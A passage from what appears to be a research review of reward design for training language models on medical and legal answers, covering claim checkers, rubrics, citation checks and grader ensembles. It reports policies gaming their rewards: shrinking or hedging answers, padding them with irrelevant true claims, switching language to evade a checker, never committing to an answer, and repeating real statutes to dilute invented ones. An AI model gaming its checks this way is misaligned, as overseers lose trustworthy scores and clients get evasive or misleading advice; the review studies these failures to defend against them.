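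### Baichuan-M3's gated penalty

*Baichuan-M3* adds a factual term but varies its strength. If $r$ is the rubric score and $h$ is the weighted share of claims that are false or uncertain, the reward is

$$R = r - \lambda(r)\,h, \qquad \lambda(r) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-10(r-0.85)/0.2}}$$

The penalty barely applies below a rubric score of 0.75 and applies almost in full above 0.95. The team wanted the policy to learn to give useful answers before it learned to avoid errors. In an earlier comparison, a fixed penalty had reduced hallucinations but badly lowered the HealthBench score, because the policy became too cautious.

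Because of the gate, an answer with many errors can get a lower reward for meeting one more criterion. The answer in the example has $r = 0.8$ and, if every claim has equal weight, $h = 0.15$. Its penalty is only about 0.01, so its reward is 0.79. If it met a ninth criterion with the same share of false claims, the gate would open and the reward would fall to 0.76, so the policy would do better to leave the criterion unmet. This can happen only when $h$ is above 8%.

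| Model | HealthBench score | Refuted claims | Uncertain claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baichuan-M3 without the factual reward | 66.2 | 4.68% | 3.64% |
| Baichuan-M3 with the factual reward | 65.1 | 2.45% | 2.07% |
| GPT-5.2-High | 63.3 | 2.37% | 2.78% |

The factual reward nearly halved the share of bad claims and lowered the HealthBench score by about one point. The result is valuable because the model has 235 billion parameters, far more than most policies in this research. But the evaluation used a more careful version of the claim checker used in training, so the two may make the same mistakes. A policy can also lower the share of bad claims by adding true ones.

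*Baichuan-M3* also compares the model's claims with its apparent internal beliefs when probed. After factual training, 44.9% of the model's refuted claims matched those beliefs, a higher share than before. The team concludes that the training mainly stopped the model from contradicting its existing knowledge, and calls the remaining errors predominantly honest. The first conclusion is plausible, but the second is hard to square with a share below half. In either case, the reward does little to correct a wrong dose that the model has learned as fact.

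### Claims and checklists together

Xie and colleagues, at the Chinese company Baidu, trained models to explain medical reports to patients. They scored each answer on a checklist that clinicians had refined, and separately on its claims. A claim counts as valid only if it is both supported and relevant to the report or the patient's question. If an answer makes $N$ claims, $V$ of them valid, and a good answer should contain about $K$ valid claims, then

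$$P = \frac{V}{N}, \qquad C = \min\left(\frac{V}{K},\,1\right), \qquad R_{\text{fact}} = \frac{2PC}{P+C}$$

The harmonic mean is low if either part is low. With $K = 20$, the example answer scores 0.85. Cutting the answer to two safe claims would reduce the score to 0.18, because $C$ would be 0.1. Adding 20 true but irrelevant claims instead would reduce the score to 0.57, because $P$ would fall by half.

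This score has a weight of 0.4 in the total reward, and the checklist and a fixed layout for the model's reasoning have weights of 0.3 each. The results below are for an 8-billion-parameter model on 250 test cases. GPT-5.2 gave the overall rating, using clinicians' instructions.

| Reward used in training | Overall rating | Claims supported | Checklist items met |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 1.63 | 93.5% | 60.7% |
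| Checklist and layout | 1.72 | 95.4% | 64.1% |
| Claims and layout | 1.75 | 95.8% | 62.8% |
| All three | 1.83 | 96.6% | 72.2% |

Combining the claim reward with the checklist produced better factual and checklist scores than using either alone. In blind comparisons, three clinicians also preferred the trained model's answers to a rival policy's on medical accuracy, by 136 cases to 85. This is stronger evidence than the model-graded scores because the clinicians' judgments were not part of the reward.

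The reward is still a sum, so it has the same weakness as the addition rule. If one of 20 expected claims is false, the total falls by 0.02, whether that claim recommends a fatal dose or misstates a detail of how a laboratory runs a test.

### Saying less, or saying nothing definite

A claim checker is also an imperfect measure, and models learn to exploit it. Ji, Kwak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Medical Checker Trainable?*, trained a small model to search medical sources and answer questions. They multiplied its reward for matching a reference answer by a factor that rose with supported claims and fell with contradicted ones. With GPT-4o-mini as the checker, the average answer shrank from 394 characters to 130. One well-supported claim was enough for the full bonus, and further claims could only lower it. The base reward probably contributed to the shortening, since its length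 component stopped rising at 80 characters.

Each repair led to a new problem. A penalty for very short answers brought the average back to 216 characters, but the policy then stopped searching in 98% of cases and answered from memory. A bonus for searching fixed that but shortened the answers again, to 141 characters. When the team later limited searches, the policy began to answer in Chinese, which the English-language checker could not handle properly. It stopped doing so after the team told it to use English.

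Ji and colleagues report that training with a weaker local checker produced better answers without these problems. Similarity to physicians' reference answers was 0.600 with the local checker and 0.591 with GPT-4o-mini, but it was 0.599 with a third checker that marked at least 97% of claims neutral and so had almost no influence on training. Each result also comes from one run. The shortcuts are useful evidence, but the scores don't show that a factual reward of moderate strength improves answers.

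Vagueness is harder to detect than brevity. One policy's answer to whether eating psoriasis flakes could cause prion disease was "It may not lead to prion disease, but avoid eating psoriasis flakes." The checker marked the answer's single claim as supported, although "may not" leaves the question open. In the acetaminophen example, the policy could replace the wrong dose with "give the dose that is right for the child's weight". No source would contradict this, and it gets the same reward as the correct figure under any of the three rules. It is also easier to learn, because the policy can produce it without having learned the dose.

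Counting claims doesn't solve this, since a vague claim still counts. A rubric can help by requiring the answer to state the dose per kilogram. The criterion then rewards the policy for being specific, and the claim check penalizes a wrong figure.

### True claims that nobody needed

Detail and relevance terms are meant to stop a policy from saying too little or from filling the answer with safe facts. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, tested both on general questions. If an answer makes $T$ claims and web searches support $F$ of them, the reward is

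$$R = \frac{F}{T+1} + \lambda\log(1+F) + \mu\,b$$

The middle term rewards detail, with diminishing returns. The last term rewards relevance and general quality, where $b$ is 1 if a model judge prefers the answer over one from the original model, and 0 otherwise. The win rates below come from a different judge, GPT-4o, which compared each policy with the original 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

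| Reward | Claims supported | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Accuracy | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, small detail weight | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, large detail weight | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

The policy with the most accurate claims had the lowest win rate. Rewarding detail but not relevance raised both factual measures because the policy added true but irrelevant general statements. In an early experiment, a policy's response to a question about the immigration lawyer Leon Wildes was a disclaimer that it had few details about him, followed by facts about immigration law. Adding the relevance term removed most of this problem and lowered accuracy by less than two points.

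The relevance term may not remove enough irrelevant claims. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026) examined a reward with similar terms and found true but irrelevant claims in about two fifths of long answers from every method that wrote at length. The reward rose with the number of these claims because the factual term outweighed the relevance term. Under Chen and colleagues' formula, 20 trivial claims would raise the accuracy term in the acetaminophen example from 0.81 to 0.90. With their relevance weight of 0.1, that gain is almost as large as the reward for winning the comparison.

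When relevance is judged claim by claim, as Xie and colleagues do, padding lowers the reward instead of merely raising it by less. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) applies the same idea to the whole rubric reward by taking a weighted harmonic mean of the rubric score and the share of the answer's statements that are both correct and necessary. With equal weights, the example answer scores 0.82, and adding 20 unnecessary claims lowers this to 0.56. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) uses a narrower test, which discards any sentence that follows from the question alone. For example, if a parent says that their child is taking acetaminophen, the answer earns no credit for repeating it.

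Rewarding the number of claims directly is riskier. In *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a reward based on the number of claims relative to the original model's answer made short, evasive answers longer but reduced accuracy. A reward for winning a comparison on informativeness barely increased the number of claims. The team suspects the judge kept preferring the shorter answers because the original model's longer ones contained so many errors.

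### Searches, old guidelines and disputed evidence

Checking every claim is slow. *Where Does Retrieval-Based Open-Ended Evaluation Fail?* (2026) reports that retrieving evidence for 27,751 medical claims took between about 5 and 27 hours, depending on the search method. At that rate, eight answers to each of 1,000 questions, with 20 claims per answer, would need between 30 hours and six and a half days of searching on one machine, plus the time to verify the claims. Chen and colleagues cut the time per answer from two minutes to under five seconds by running the steps in parallel, but they used 32 high-end graphics processors for the checking alone. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) avoids some of the delay by preparing a list of relevant facts for each question before training.

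The Baichuan team saves verdicts and reuses them, since answers to the same question make many of the same claims. This removed about 85% of external searches. But the system also reuses a verdict when a new claim is only close in meaning to an old one, and the team says the system can confuse claims with slightly different doses. "15 milligrams per kilogram" and "150 milligrams per kilogram" differ by one character, so the false claim could be given the true one's verdict. The team's remedy includes grouping claims by similarity of meaning, which could repeat the mistake. A safer system would reuse a verdict only if every number and unit matched.

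Saved verdicts and fixed collections of documents also go out of date. If a guideline changes, a verifier that uses the old version will penalise the policy for giving the new advice. Live search reduces this risk, but it can return both the old and new guidelines, and the verifier must then determine which one applies in the patient's country.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't settle whether a medical claim is true. In *Decide less, communicate more* (2025), experts judged medical claims from Reddit posts against research abstracts, and their agreement remained low even after the team clarified the instructions. The team then removed claims that randomised trials could not verify and specified the patients, treatment and outcome for the others. A training system that forces a verdict on every claim turns such disagreements into rewards and penalties. It would be better to leave disputed claims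 out of the score or reward the answer for saying that experts disagree.

Relying on the verifier's own knowledge avoids the searches, but it seems to remove much of the benefit. When Xie and colleagues kept the claim reward but switched off retrieval, 94.3% of claims were supported, which was lower than both the 96.6% for the full method and the 95.4% with no claim reward. Jin and colleagues also score accuracy without looking anything up, using a reward model trained on good answers and deliberately damaged ones, including some with wrong doses. Such a model can recognise errors like those in its training data, but it cannot look up a drug or dose it has not learned.

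## Legal answers: citations, statutes and the duty to answer

Legal answers usually name their sources, because a legal claim carries little weight unless a statute or an earlier court decision supports it. A program can therefore look up the citation, whereas a medical fact checker often has to find a source before it can judge a claim. But confirming that a citation exists doesn't show that the legal claim is right. A real statute may belong to another state, may have come into force after the events in dispute, or may be irrelevant to the client's problem.

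Legal writing also has a style that is easy to imitate. Case names, Latin terms and long formal sentences can make an answer look expert to a client who can't check the law, and may do the same for a grader, even when the answer leaves out whether the client can sue.

### Rewarding the look of legal writing

In a workshop paper, Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on a reward that measures only style:

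$$r = 1.0\,\tilde c + 0.7\,\tilde l + 0.3\,\tilde w$$

Here $c$ is the number of citations in the response, $l$ the number of legal terms and $w$ the number of words. The tilde means that each count is measured in standard deviations from the original model's average, with a limit of 3 in either direction. The reward does not depend on whether the response answers the question correctly, or even whether it answers it at all.

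Sahoo and Shenk made this formula by hand to demonstrate the failure. No lawyer wrote criteria for it, and no grader judged the answers. The experiment therefore shows what happens when the reward depends only on style. It gives little evidence of how often an expert rubric would fail in the same way, and it doesn't test any defence.

The questions came from 16 yes-or-no tasks in LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tests. The tasks cover subjects such as hearsay, jurisdiction and consumer contracts. The prompt required each response to end with "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No". The policy trained on 476 questions, and the table shows its results on 320 others.

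| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered correctly | 50.0% | 7.2% |
| Responses with a properly formatted answer | 90.0% | 10.9% |
| Accuracy when it gave an answer | 55.6% | 65.7% |
| Citations per response | 0.06 | 0.61 |
| Legal terms per response | 0.09 | 1.08 |
| Average length in words | 107 | 193 |

Accuracy fell on all 16 tasks, to zero on nine of them. One question was about a contract's severability clause, which keeps the rest of a contract valid if one part is unlawful. Before training, the model's entire response was "Answer: Yes", which was correct. After training, it wrote 203 words about severability and never answered the question.

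That response contained no citations and none of the legal terms that the reward counted. Length had the smallest weight in the formula but changed the most, probably because responses in a GRPO group almost always differ in length, while few of the original model's responses contained a citation.

### Evasive or cut off

The drop in formatted answers accounts for the whole drop in accuracy, but it's unclear why the answers disappeared. The policy could write at most 256 tokens (word fragments) in both training and testing. Its average response grew from 136 tokens at the start of training to about 250 in the second half. The answer had to come last, so a response cut off at the limit didn't include it.

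The reward encouraged the model to write up to the 256-token limit. The score rose with length up to about 308 words, but 256 tokens held only about 193 words in the test. A response that stopped early to give its answer therefore scored slightly lower than one that continued until it was cut off. Ten more words add only about 0.045 points on Sahoo and Shenk's scale, but nothing in the reward favored stopping earlier.

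Sahoo and Shenk call the result strategic abstention and prove that a policy that never answers can score at least as well as one that does. The proof assumes that answering doesn't change the number of citations, legal terms or words. Under that assumption, a long essay scores the same whether or not it ends with an answer. Answering therefore affects the reward only if the responses that answer are shorter or the limit cuts them off. This makes the limit a likely cause, though it doesn't rule out a learned habit of avoiding the question.

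Raising the trained policy's length limit would distinguish the two explanations, but Sahoo and Shenk leave that test for later work. The result would matter to a developer because a higher limit would restore answers that had been cut off but would not help a policy that had learned not to commit to an answer.

The accuracy of the remaining answers doesn't show whether the policy kept its legal ability. It was right on 23 of the 35 questions it answered, which is consistent with a true accuracy of 49% to 79%. On a smaller set of 84 questions, it answered five and got one right. The study also used only one model, one random seed and one set of weights.

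### Paying for an answer

Sahoo and Shenk propose three remedies, all untested. One is to add a correctness term of +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for none. They calculate that this term would need a weight above about 2 for a short correct answer to compete with a long essay, because "Answer: Yes" alone scores about −1.1 on the style reward, while the trained policy averaged about 1.0.

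Even that weight may be too low. The original model was right only 55.6% of the time when it answered, so answering would earn an average of 0.11 points before weighting. Unless training also made the model more accurate, the weight would have to be nearly 19 for short answers to break even on average.

Another remedy is to penalise responses without a formatted answer. Sahoo and Shenk estimate that a penalty of 0.5 would be enough. This is far more than the reward the policy would lose by leaving room for two words at the end of an essay, but much less than it would lose by giving a short answer. They also suggest putting the answer first and no longer rewarding extra length beyond a point below the token limit. Those changes are easy to make, and putting the answer first also helps clients, who shouldn't have to search an essay to find out whether their claim has expired.

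A penalty for not answering can encourage guessing, however. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$, and no answer earns $a$. A policy that is right with probability $p$ gains by answering only if

$$p > \frac{a+c}{1+c}$$

With a loss of $c = 1$ for a wrong answer and a reward of $a = 0$ for not answering, a model maximizes its expected reward by answering whenever its chance of being right is above 50%. If the developer lowers $a$ to −0.5, the threshold drops to 25%, so guessing earns more on average than not answering on every yes-or-no question. Raising $c$ to 3 and leaving $a$ at 0 moves the threshold to 75%. The right setting depends on how much harm a wrong answer would do compared with no answer.

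Real clients often leave out facts that decide the case, and a good lawyer asks for them. *PLawBench* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes 60 consultation tasks built around this problem, separate from the case-analysis questions that Lv and colleagues used for training. The clients are vague or emotional, or conceal something unfavourable. Some say they were "defrauded" when the facts don't meet the legal definition of fraud. Each criterion covers an essential fact the client left out, and the model earns credit for asking about it.

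Whether a model should commit to an answer therefore depends on the question. The earlier criterion against hedging allows for this, because it accepts an answer that either says the claim is too late or names the missing fact that would settle the question. A general reward for committing would push the model to say yes or no even when the client hasn't given the date of the breach.

### A citation that looks real

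The third remedy is to credit only citations that appear in a case-law database. Sahoo and Shenk recommend it because their own automatic check proved useless. The check accepts a full citation if the law report's name is on a list and the volume, page and year are within plausible ranges. It accepts a bare case name if each party's name has at least three letters.

On the 84-question set, their program extracted 12 case names, eight of them distinct, from the trained policy's responses, and all 12 passed. *Boxx v. Long* appeared five times, which suggests the policy had memorised it. *Bowers v. Hardy* resembles the real US Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. But the program kept only one word for each party, so *Shoe v. Washington* is probably a correct reference to *International Shoe v. Washington*.

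Sahoo and Shenk didn't look up the case names, so the number of false ones is unknown. Any two words with a "v." between them would pass such a loose test, so only a database lookup could expose an invented case.

They had also designed a score from 0 to 1 to detect lawyerly style during training. It rose from 0.84 to 0.98 and stopped distinguishing between responses, because it depended almost entirely on length, which the reward was already increasing.

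### Repeating a genuine statute

Looking up the law doesn't prevent gaming if the reward counts the results badly. Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, trained models mainly on Chinese court cases and gave them a reward for citing authentic statutes. For each citation in the model's reasoning, a program finds the real statute closest in meaning to the text the model attributes to it. The citation passes if the name and number match and the attributed text appears word for word in the official version. If $G$ citations are genuine and $F$ are false, the reward is

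$$S = \frac{G}{G+F}$$

Reasoning with no citations scores 0. Because $G$ counts every mention, a response can raise its score by repeating genuine citations. A response that cites two genuine statutes and an invented one scores 0.67. If it repeats one of the genuine statutes nine more times, it scores 11/12, or 0.92, even though the invented statute is still there.

Hu and colleagues tested whether a policy would learn this. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B on legal reasoning, then trained it with rewards for the legal tasks themselves plus the statute reward. They kept the statute reward on throughout one run, and in the other used their own method, LABPO, which switched it off when it stopped helping.

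| Training | Score for applying statutes | Statute reward | Citations per response | Mentions of each correct and relevant statute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning only | 0.667 | 0.542 | 3.18 | 1.21 |
| Statute reward always on | 0.669 | 0.934 | 12.46 | 4.87 |
| Statute reward managed by LABPO | 0.681 | 0.761 | 4.27 | 1.48 |

When the reward was always on, the policy cited nearly four times as many statutes, mostly through repetition, and applied the law no better. The averages suggest that false citations fell from roughly 1.5 to 0.8 per response. But even if they had stayed at 1.5, the extra citations would have raised the reward to about 0.88, so most of the increase came from diluting the false citations.

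The same exploit would defeat Sahoo and Shenk's third remedy as they describe it. Their reward would count the citations found in the database, so a policy could cite one real case ten times and earn credit for each mention.

The word-for-word test also has a weakness that Hu and colleagues don't examine. A policy can pass by quoting only part of a provision, while an accurate paraphrase fails. If a statute allows six years "unless the contract is under seal", a quotation that omits the exception still matches the text but may mislead the client.

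### Retiring a reward that has stopped helping

Hu and colleagues limit how long the policy trains on the statute reward. An alternative is to count each statute once, which would remove the benefit of repetition. Their method, Lifecycle-Aware Backtrackable Policy Optimization (LABPO), separates primary rewards from auxiliary ones. Primary rewards measure performance on the task itself, such as predicting the correct criminal charge, and are always on. Auxiliary rewards encourage habits that may help, and only one is on at a time. There are six auxiliary rewards: two for output layout and one each for citation format, formal style, authentic statutes, and statutes that support the conclusion.

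1. The method adds one auxiliary reward to the primary ones and trains with GRPO.
2. At regular intervals, it tests the policy on a development set, which contains cases kept out of training and separate from the final test. It saves the checkpoint with the best score.
3. It leaves the reward on for at least $H$ of these tests, so that one bad result can't end it.
4. After that, it retires the reward if the best development score has risen by less than a small amount $\epsilon$ over the last $H$ intervals.
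5. It restores the best checkpoint from the period when the reward was on. This includes the optimiser's state, the learning-rate schedule and the step count, so the training after that peak has no further effect.
6. It turns on the next auxiliary reward. After the last one, it continues with the primary rewards alone until training reaches its planned length or the score stops improving.

Suppose $H$ is 4, $\epsilon$ is 0.002, and the development score starts at 0.760. The next six tests give 0.764, 0.770, 0.769, 0.768, 0.766 and 0.765. At the fourth test, the best score is still 0.010 higher than it was four intervals earlier, so the reward stays on. At the sixth, the best score hasn't risen for four intervals, so the method retires the reward and returns to the checkpoint from the second test.

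In the repetition experiment, LABPO limited the exploit but did not remove it, since the policy still cited more statutes than before reinforcement learning. LABPO can only counter gaming that holds back the development score. If repetition and legal skill rise together, the reward stays on and the repetition continues.

The overall gain was small. Hu and colleagues measured it on ChJGBench, a benchmark of 3,462 Chinese criminal, civil and administrative cases:

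| Training after fine-tuning | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 0.7667 |
| Primary rewards only | 0.7684 |
| Primary rewards and all six auxiliary rewards at once | 0.7671 |
| Auxiliary rewards in turn, without restoring checkpoints | 0.7718 |
| Full LABPO | 0.7786 |

Fine-tuning raised the score from 0.6406 to 0.7667, and LABPO then raised it to 0.7786. Using all the auxiliary rewards together was no better than using none, which supports managing them one at a time. But the differences are close to ordinary variation. When Hu and colleagues tried five orders of the six rewards, starting from the model without fine-tuning, the results ranged from 0.6671 to 0.6735, a spread about half as large as LABPO's gain. The comparison also doesn't include ordinary GRPO stopped at its best development score, so it can't show how much LABPO adds beyond early stopping.

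The differences were much larger when Gemini 3 Pro compared the models' reasoning without access to the final test scores. It rated the final model's reasoning more helpful than that of DeepSeek-R1, a far larger model, in 70.2% of cases, compared with 18.4% for the original Qwen3-8B. But Gemini also supplied the auxiliary rewards for style and for statutes that support the conclusion, so the policy had been trained partly on the judge's preferences. Gemini's verdicts did match the combined judgement of three legally trained annotators 84% of the time.

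LABPO depends on a development score that the auxiliary rewards can't easily inflate. For many tasks, that score can come from court cases, because the judgment records the charge, the sentence or the sum to be paid. A letter advising a client whether to settle has no recorded outcome to compare it with, so the score would have to come from a rubric or a grader, whose faults would affect LABPO.

### Four checks on a citation

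The two experiments and the errors lawyers find in models' answers suggest four separate checks. The examples in the table are invented and use the client whose six-year deadline to sue over a 2018 breach of contract has passed.

| Check | An answer that fails it | How to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| The authority exists | Cites an invented case in which the six years restarted after a complaint | Look up the name, number and quoted text in an official database |
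| It applies to these events | Cites another state's statute, or one repealed before 2018 | Compare its jurisdiction and dates with the client's facts |
| It supports the point | Cites the real six-year rule as proof that the client can still sue | Read the passage against the claim the answer makes |
| It earns credit once | Cites the right section five times for five times the credit | Merge repeated citations before scoring |

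Models fail the first three checks in different ways. Shi and colleagues analysed weak answers from six leading models to Chinese case-analysis questions. Five of the models cited old or repealed versions of statutes. Three gave the right citation but described its content wrongly, so a lookup of the number alone would have passed them. Five misapplied a statute, for example by confusing a general rule with a special one. All six also left out essential statutes, which no check on the citations in an answer can detect. (The analysis records which errors occurred, not how often.)

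A statute that is no longer in force may still govern a contract broken before its repeal, so a date check that accepts only current law would penalise the correct answer. A later court may also have overruled a case that still appears in the database. The developer has to give the verifier the date and place of the events along with the citation.

Deciding whether an authority supports a point requires judgement, so a model usually has to do it. Hu and colleagues had Gemini score statutes 1 if they directly supported the conclusion, 0.5 if they possibly supported it, and 0 if they were irrelevant or contradicted it. In the run they describe in detail, the development score had levelled off under the authenticity reward and began rising again when the support reward replaced it. This is weak evidence that support matters beyond authenticity, because the policy had also been reset to its best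 checkpoint in between.

A citation should earn credit only if it passes all of the first three checks, since a genuine but irrelevant statute doesn't help the client. Merging repeated citations stops the model from earning that credit more than once. False citations also need a penalty, because otherwise the model loses no points by inventing a case, and doing so may raise its score on other criteria. Nobody appears to have trained a model on legal answers with all four checks.

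A lawyer can do much of this work in advance by listing the right authorities in the rubric, as Shi and colleagues' experts did. The grader then only has to compare the answer with the list. But the list doesn't catch false citations added alongside the correct ones, so the database lookup is still necessary for any citation the lawyer didn't list.

A list can also be too narrow, because several cases may establish the same principle. *Autodata* (2026), which has models write legal questions and rubrics for training, tells its reviewing model to watch for criteria that name one case without accepting an analogous one. Such a criterion rewards recalling the case's name and fails an answer that relies on an equally good precedent. For the expired claim, a better criterion would accept any authority that sets or applies the six-year limit and require the answer to state when the period began.

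### Defences tested on lawyers' rubrics

Lv and colleagues' comparison of scoring rules comes closest to testing defences on lawyer-written rubrics. Reducing credit when a prerequisite fails raised scores on PLawBench by about seven points over a weighted sum. Shi and colleagues' 39 legal experts wrote the rubrics. They were practising lawyers and doctoral candidates who had all passed China's national legal qualification exam.

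The legal part of the experiment was small: Lv and colleagues trained on 200 case-analysis questions and tested on 50. Scores varied by less than one point between random seeds, but that doesn't show how much they would vary with a different 50 test questions. The gain did appear again in a single run with a larger policy of 30 billion parameters (71.2 to 78.3). Adding the method to three existing ways of training with rubrics also raised scores, by 3.7 to 6.7 points.

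Lv and colleagues' legal rubrics had only four criteria on average, although Shi and colleagues report about 14 scored items per case-analysis question. Lv and colleagues probably used the four main parts of each score sheet (conclusion, facts, reasoning and statutes) and gave partial credit within each. Their program found no dependencies in 29% of the legal rubrics, so for those rubrics the method gave the same reward as the weighted sum.

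Like the medical results, these are rubric scores, so they can't show whether the policy also learned to game the rubrics. Lv and colleagues didn't check the citations against a database either.

No other published study appears to compare defences in legal training with rubrics that lawyers wrote. That includes held-out stopping, atomic criteria, criteria against known exploits and rubrics that change during training. Most legal projects take their rewards from elsewhere:

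- *Unilaw-R1* (2025) adds up rewards for a correct answer, the required format and legal validity, with a model judging validity against the intended solution.
- *LexReward* (2026) turns a classification of legal quality into rubrics and preference data, which it uses to train a reward model.
- *LegalEvolver* (2026) trains a model to search legal databases and predict judgments. It compares successful and failed attempts at the same case to produce 12 rubrics for judging searches, one for each combination of four search tools and three aims.

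Rubrics written by models may be a poor substitute for lawyers' criteria. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of how well reward models choose between legal answers, had language models write a short rubric for each question before comparing the answers. This didn't consistently improve their choices. The paper suggests this is because the models' rubrics relied on general qualities such as clarity and completeness, while lawyers' rubrics addressed the specific legal issue. A policy can satisfy general criteria with the same long, confident prose that Sahoo and Shenk's reward produced.

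Developers could run the missing experiments with existing material, since both PLawBench and PRBench contain lawyer-written criteria, but they would need to choose the final judges carefully. In one of Shi and colleagues' examples, about a couple who divorced on paper but kept living together, a judge without a rubric gave an answer 76.5 points out of 80. With the lawyers' rubric, the same answer got 49. It earned only 5 of the 20 points for statutes, partly because it left out the rule on dividing jointly owned property. In medicine, judges without rubrics noticed faults that the rubrics missed, but a judge of legal answers that doesn't look up the law may reward an answer for being persuasive.

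Results from one legal system may not hold in another. PLawBench covers Chinese law, in which an answer can often rest on a numbered article of a code. In the United States or England, the answer may depend on a line of court decisions, so a verifier would have to work out what each case decided and whether later courts still follow it.

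## Stronger graders and groups of graders

Splitting criteria, grouping them, or checking citations helps only if the grader's verdicts are mostly right. To improve the verdicts, a developer can use a stronger grader, combine several graders from different model families, or ask one grader the same question several times.

Running the same grader on an answer several times removes only random errors, which vary between attempts. A grader that reads "contact a doctor if the fever does not settle" as urgent advice will probably read it the same way five times. Repeated grading for *SWE Atlas* showed that atomic criteria leave little randomness to remove. Graders from different model families can also outvote an error that only one of them makes. A stronger grader can correct errors that all the weaker ones share, such as overlooking the danger of a fever at six weeks old, but a developer who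 uses it alone has no other grader to reveal its systematic errors.

### Choosing one grader

Developers usually choose a grader by comparing its verdicts with experts' verdicts. Akyürek and colleagues had two experts and three candidate graders mark answers from GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 PRBench tasks:

| Compared with the experts | Cohen's kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.605 | 0.802 |
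| o4-mini | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.535 | 0.765 |
| The other expert | 0.589 | 0.813 |

Two of the models agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other, so the team chose o4-mini for its lower cost. The agreement figures combine law and finance, so they don't show how well any grader agrees with lawyers.

HealthBench also uses macro-F1. *ClinConsensus* (2026), a Chinese medical benchmark, explains that macro-F1 is less easily distorted than raw agreement when most criteria are met. If answers meet 90% of the criteria, a grader that marks every criterion as met agrees with the experts 90% of the time, but its macro-F1 is 0.47.

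Agreement looks lower in medicine. *JHealthBench-L* (2026), a Japanese adaptation of HealthBench, tested graders on 52 of the original English cases. The graders' agreement scores with physicians were 0.667 to 0.674, compared with 0.728 between physicians. On the Japanese version, two physicians scored 0.756 for agreement with each other, but 0.858 and 0.898 for agreement with the final adjudicated verdicts. A developer should test graders against adjudicated verdicts where possible, because even a perfect grader would seem to make mistakes when compared with one physician.

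High agreement on ordinary answers doesn't guarantee a safe reward, as the weak grader in Mahmoud and colleagues' runs showed.

### Rules for combining verdicts

With several graders, the developer also needs a rule for disagreements. Suppose three graders mark two answers to the question about the baby with a fever. The first is the long answer with the vague line about contacting a doctor. One careless grader credits that line as urgent assessment and gives the answer 10 out of 10, while the other two correctly give it 7. The second answer is better because it advises urgent assessment and omits only the routine line about professionals, so all three graders give it 8.

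| Rule | Long answer | Better answer |
|---|---|---|
| Careless grader alone | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Mean of the three scores | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Majority on each criterion | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Unanimity on each criterion | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Lowest of the three scores | 0.70 | 0.80 |
| Mean minus standard deviation | 0.66 | 0.80 |

Averaging the graders' scores lets one careless grader erase the better answer's lead. The other rules restore the lead, but they differ greatly in how much a good answer loses when graders wrongly reject criteria. Suppose an answer meets all five criteria, but one grader wrongly rejects urgent assessment, another rejects taking the temperature, and the third rejects the list of causes. The answer scores 1.00 under a majority vote on each criterion, 0.70 if the lowest of the three graders' scores is used, and 0.30 if each criterion requires unanimity, because all three mistakes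 then count.

### Independent errors and shared ones

The value of a group of graders depends on how often its members make the same mistake. Suppose each of three graders wrongly credits 10% of unmet criteria. If their errors are independent, at least two make the same mistake on 2.8% of those criteria, and all three do on 0.1%.

Now suppose that half of each grader's errors come from a shared blind spot, which misleads all three on 5% of unmet criteria. Each grader then makes independent errors on about 5.3% of the rest, which keeps its total at 10%. If $s$ is the shared error rate and $q$ the independent one,

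$$P(\text{majority wrong}) = s + (1-s)(3q^2 - 2q^3), \qquad P(\text{all wrong}) = s + (1-s)q^3$$

The table also shows the other kind of mistake, assuming that each grader rejects 10% of the criteria an answer meets and that these errors overlap in the same way.

| Mistake | One grader | Majority of three | Unanimity of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credits an unmet criterion, independent errors | 10% | 2.8% | 0.1% |
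| Credits an unmet criterion, half of errors shared | 10% | 5.8% | 5.0% |
| Rejects a met criterion, independent errors | 10% | 2.8% | 27.1% |
| Rejects a met criterion, half of errors shared | 10% | 5.8% | 19.2% |

With the shared blind spot, requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority reduces undeserved credit by less than one percentage point, but it increases the share of deserved credit withheld from 5.8% to 19.2%. If only one answer in a GRPO group recommends urgent assessment, a single mistaken grader can then remove the reward for the advice that most needs reinforcing. Unanimity makes sense only if the graders' errors are nearly independent or false credit does much more harm than a missed reward.

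Real graders make many of the same errors. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) estimated that ten open-weight graders provided only as much evidence as 3.51 independent ones, even when all ten agreed. Using graders from different model families has limited benefit. On one dataset, errors were clearly more correlated within families than between them, but ten graders were still equivalent to only 3.36 independent ones. Two Qwen graders that differed only in their training seed had error correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

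*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reached a similar result, with nine graders equivalent to about 2.2 independent votes. The panel did not meaningfully outperform its best member, and adding graders beyond five barely helped. Reweighting the votes can't supply information that the graders lack.

These estimates describe graders judging fixed sets of answers. In training, if one kind of vague sentence fools every grader, the policy can use it increasingly often, which would raise the 5% in the example.

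### Lessons from reward-model ensembles

Researchers had tried combining judges before rubric training became common. They used reward models, which learn from human preferences to give an answer a single score. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, trained five small reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model supplied the preference labels and served as the true score. They compared the mean, the lowest score, and the mean minus a penalty for disagreement:

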